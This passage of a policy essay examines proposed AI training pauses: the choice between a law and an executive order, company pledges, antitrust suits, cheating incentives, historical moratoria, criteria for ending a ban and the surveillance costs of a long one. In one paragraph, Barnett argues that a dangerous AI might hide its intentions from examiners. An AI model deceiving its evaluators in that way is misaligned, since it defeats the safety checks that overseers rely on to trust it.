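*We're not ready* makes a more hopeful case for an American ban without a treaty. It argues that a moratorium passed by Congress on training runs larger than today's would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home and none abroad, because other governments would see that the United States took the danger seriously. A pause by executive order would probably be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. The essay offers these guesses with very little confidence. But the distinction between a law and an order seems sound, since companies that expect a ban to end at the next election will prepare for its end.

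### Companies that would stop if their rivals did

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had written that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other laboratories verifiably did the same. OpenAI had written that it expected coordination, including slowing frontier development, to become more important. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed after the hack of Hugging Face that the company had paused training on the models involved. He said OpenAI might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

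A company gives up very little by promising to stop if everyone else stops, as long as nobody can check what the others are doing. Every company could make that promise sincerely without any of them stopping. A law that applied to every company would meet the condition, at least within one country, and companies that had made the promise would find it harder to argue against such a law.

Talking about a slowdown also created legal trouble for AI companies. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies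 could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A ban would solve this problem. Companies that stop because the law requires it are not conspiring, and American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law. So developers who want to slow down have a reason to prefer legislation to a private agreement. However, a licensing law would give them the same protection. President Trump has also resisted any slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

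### Pausing now or later

Katja Grace returned to the subject in the summer of 2026, while the order against Fable and Mythos was still in force. She had often heard people say that the world should pause AI at some point, but not yet. Some wanted to stop at the last possible moment, so that safety researchers would have the most advanced AI to work with. Others seemed to think that politicians would allow only one pause, or that the public would turn against AI safety if a pause came and nothing terrible happened.

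Grace thought that these reasons were weak and that the world should pause as soon as possible. She argued that governments could not stop AI the moment they decided to, and that nobody could tell quite how dangerous the newest models were. She also expected one pause to make the next one easier, because the machinery for pausing would already exist and people would have seen that a pause was possible.

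Some readers doubted this last point because of COVID-19. Many people resented the lockdowns, and one reader wasn't sure the world was any readier for a pandemic than in 2020. Another replied that a pause on AI research would hardly affect most people's lives. That depends on what the pause covers. A halt to training would leave existing chatbots running, whereas the Fable order took away a product people were already using.

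The Fable order persuaded several readers that the government could act fast. One argued that the government could get about 80% of the way to a pause by telling the big American labs to stop and settling the details later. Others answered that the order had not restricted development, and feared that in a real emergency an order to stop would come too late.

An international halt would take much longer. According to one reader, campaigners would first have to win over politicians and the public, and experts would have to work out how to track chips. Governments would negotiate, probably fail and negotiate again, and the agreement might take effect two years after that. If training methods improved sixfold a year over those two years, developers would end up needing only a thirty-sixth as much computation for the same result, so negotiators would have to set a much lower limit than the one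 they started with.

This favours preparing early, whether or not one supports pausing early, because a lasting ban needs support from a legislature, cooperation from other countries and a way to locate chips.

### Exemptions for the armed forces

A government could make a ban easier to pass by exempting its own military and intelligence agencies. Yudkowsky ruled out such an exemption, but one of Grace's readers expected a real pause to let the National Security Agency keep the most advanced AI. The summary of Sanders and Casar's bill says that no "person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. American courts usually presume that "person" excludes the government, so Congress would have to make clear that the ban covered the Pentagon.

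AI's usefulness in secret also makes cheating more tempting. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a contributor to Anima Labs known as antra points out that weapons of mass destruction aren't much use to a country unless its rivals know about them, whereas AI is useful even in secret. According to antra, national security officials mostly expect treaties to hinder secret work, not end it. That may be good enough for most weapons, but antra thinks it would fail for AI, and expects someone to break any ban on training new models within three or four years. This is a guess, and Plan A's calculations suggest that a small secret project would need much longer to gain a decisive advantage.

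Cheating also depends on what people expect to happen at the end. antra thinks politics would make it virtually impossible to lift a pause, and that rational people would foresee this. Suppose that a company has a chance *c* of getting caught if it cheats, which would cost it everything, and that it expects the ban to end with probability *q*. If a frontier system is worth the same either way, cheating pays when

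1 − *c* > *q*

With a 60% chance of getting caught, the company would cheat if it thought the ban had less than a 40% chance of ending. The formula leaves out prison, what the company would lose by waiting, and the fear of killing everyone. Still, a believable plan for lifting a ban might help keep it in force.

### How earlier moratoria ended

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett's contribution to the 2023 debate, divides moratoria on technology into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. The first group includes the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms), the 2014 moratorium on experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, and the FDA's partial halt to consumer genetic tests in 2013. The second includes moratoria on human cloning, editing embryos and testing nuclear weapons above ground.

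The informal moratorium on nuclear testing that began in 1958 collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a test ban treaty until 1963, and that treaty still allowed underground tests.

The moratoria that ended quickly matter more to the argument about blunt bans, because each ended when experts produced something to replace it. Biologists met in 1975 to agree on safety precautions for splicing genes, and the American government issued detailed guidelines the next year. Officials resumed funding for the virus experiments in 2017, after setting up a system to review risky proposals individually. The FDA began authorising the genetic tests in 2015 after examining evidence of their accuracy. If no one had been able to make these judgements, the moratoria might have lasted much longer.

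After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, the German government suspended its oldest reactors for three months. None of them restarted, and that summer parliament voted to close all the others by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023. But in 2002 Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and it had postponed the closures only a few months before Fukushima. The moratorium lasted because a large political movement had wanted to end nuclear power for decades.

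An AI pause could attract similar support from people who mainly want to protect jobs or the environment, whatever its first sponsors intended. In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that society would impose open-ended legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He did not calculate this estimate from data, but the wide range seems reasonable.

### Deciding that the danger has passed

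A ban can end in several ways, and the safer ones require more judgement.

| When the ban ends | Who proposed it | What somebody must judge |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | The open letter of March 2023 | Nothing, but AI may be no safer by then |
| When a new agency has its rules ready | Sanders and Casar, for their pause | Whether the rules work, then each new model |
| When there is scientific consensus and strong public support | The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* | Which scientists count, and what they agree on |
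| When the next step carries negligible catastrophic risk | *We’re not ready* | The risk of a system that nobody has built |
| Never | Some opponents of AI | Nothing |

*We're not ready* proposes making the judgement many times. Developers would advance a little, pause until they understood the result and then advance again, perhaps for decades. This may be the safest way to build superintelligence, but it requires a more capable agency than ordinary licensing does.

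Barnett thinks AI systems might never pass a strict safety test. A dangerous AI might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely, so companies might be unable for decades or even centuries to prove that a system was safe. Compute overhang would make it harder to decide to lift the pause. The overhang would grow as the pause went on, and a nervous government might keep extending the pause to avoid a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended.

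Another of Grace's readers argued that an agency that exists only to prevent a technology never gains a reason to allow it. Its director would be blamed for any accident after the ban ended, and might lose most of the agency's staff and budget. The reader's example was American nuclear power. But regulation was only one cause of that industry's decline, and a president has since pushed the nuclear regulator to speed up.

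Politicians can also end a ban without waiting for the experts. Americans repealed Prohibition in 1933 although alcohol was no safer than before. Repeal needed a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states, but drinkers wanted alcohol back and governments wanted the tax revenue. A very rich industry, and perhaps the military, would press for an end to a ban on frontier AI. The ban might end because its opponents won an election, or because people decided after several years without a disaster that the danger had never been real. So an incompetent government could lift a ban far too late or far too early, and the ban's simplicity would not help anyone choose the right time.

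Supporters of a ban can reply that delay gives governments time to become competent. Winter and Bullock say it takes years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing, which is a good reason to start now. A pause would give officials those years without a new frontier model arriving every few months, and they could practise on existing models. But legislators might lose interest in paying for the work once a ban had removed the immediate threat. One commenter on Belrose's essay thought a pause would help only if governments used it to build institutions that would reduce the risk afterwards.

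The value of this delay depends on how quickly officials improve. Suppose the first superintelligence submitted for approval has a 50% chance of being lethal. If the agency would wrongly approve a lethal system 30% of the time today, the risk of catastrophe is 15% (0.5 × 0.3). If ten years of preparation cut its error rate to 10%, the risk would fall to 5%, a gain of ten percentage points. About 7% of people would die of other causes during those ten years, so even on the extreme assumption that AI would have saved all of them, the delay would be worthwhile for people now alive. If the error rate fell only to 20%, the gain would be five points, and on the same assumption the delay would not be worthwhile for them.

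These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why anyone arguing for a temporary ban has to assume that officials are bad at judging AI now and will get much better at it before the ban ends. If officials were already good at it, licensing would be enough.

People who would accept a permanent halt don't need anyone to decide when superintelligence is safe. One reader of Clare's post suggested spending a million years on AI safety research, which is 0.1% of the billion years Earth may remain habitable. Barnett notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom once suggested that a delay of more than ten million years could be worth a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction. Ten million years is 1% of civilisation's future if it could last a billion years.

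Barnett objects that this reasoning assumes that people alive today are replaceable and that civilisation would be just as valuable after millions of years of change. Most voters would probably find the first assumption hard to accept, since they would be the ones who went without the medicines.

### The price of a long ban

The argument's last premise is that too much restriction is acceptable, given the stakes. This is easier to believe about a short ban than a long one. Researchers probably learn less from each extra year of safety work than from the year before, while Barnett expects some of a ban's harms to grow.

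Enforcement is one of these drawbacks. Barnett writes that the price of computing has fallen by half every two to three years since 1945. An international ban that made chips eleven times more expensive might therefore keep the price above its starting level for only seven to ten years. A treaty that closed the chip factories would slow this trend, but not the improvement in training methods. Barnett thinks governments would eventually have to restrict ordinary speech about AI research and stop every country from cheating. They can't even stop countries from becoming tax havens, and countries would have far more to gain from AI.

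Barnett concludes that keeping a ban for more than a few decades might require a global police state, and that habits formed under it could outlast the ban. He cites as evidence that East Germans vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do, long after reunification. He would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence for that was strong enough. A supporter of a thirty-year ban could accept most of this and still hope to finish the safety research before such severe surveillance became necessary.

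A critic who advised the American government on chip export controls sees a danger much sooner. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can control it without monitoring how people use the electricity. AI chips have thousands of legitimate uses, and the critic spent months looking for a way to block only dangerous uses without invading everyone's privacy, but found none. Whoever ran a system to control the chips would have great power over a resource that every industry needs, at a time when democracy is weakening in many countries.

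Alexander answers that treaties usually fail by being too weak. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, fits this claim well, as do the climate promises that many governments broke. But a weak treaty can still encourage harsh laws at home. The international drug treaties have no police force of their own, yet governments that signed them have tapped telephones, searched homes and imprisoned enormous numbers of people to enforce their drug laws.

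A military exemption would make this danger much worse, because the government that controlled everyone else's chips would also have the only legal frontier AI. A ban that also covered the military would deny a would-be dictator frontier AI, the most useful tool. If one company or country would otherwise win an open race, such a ban might leave power less concentrated than the race would.
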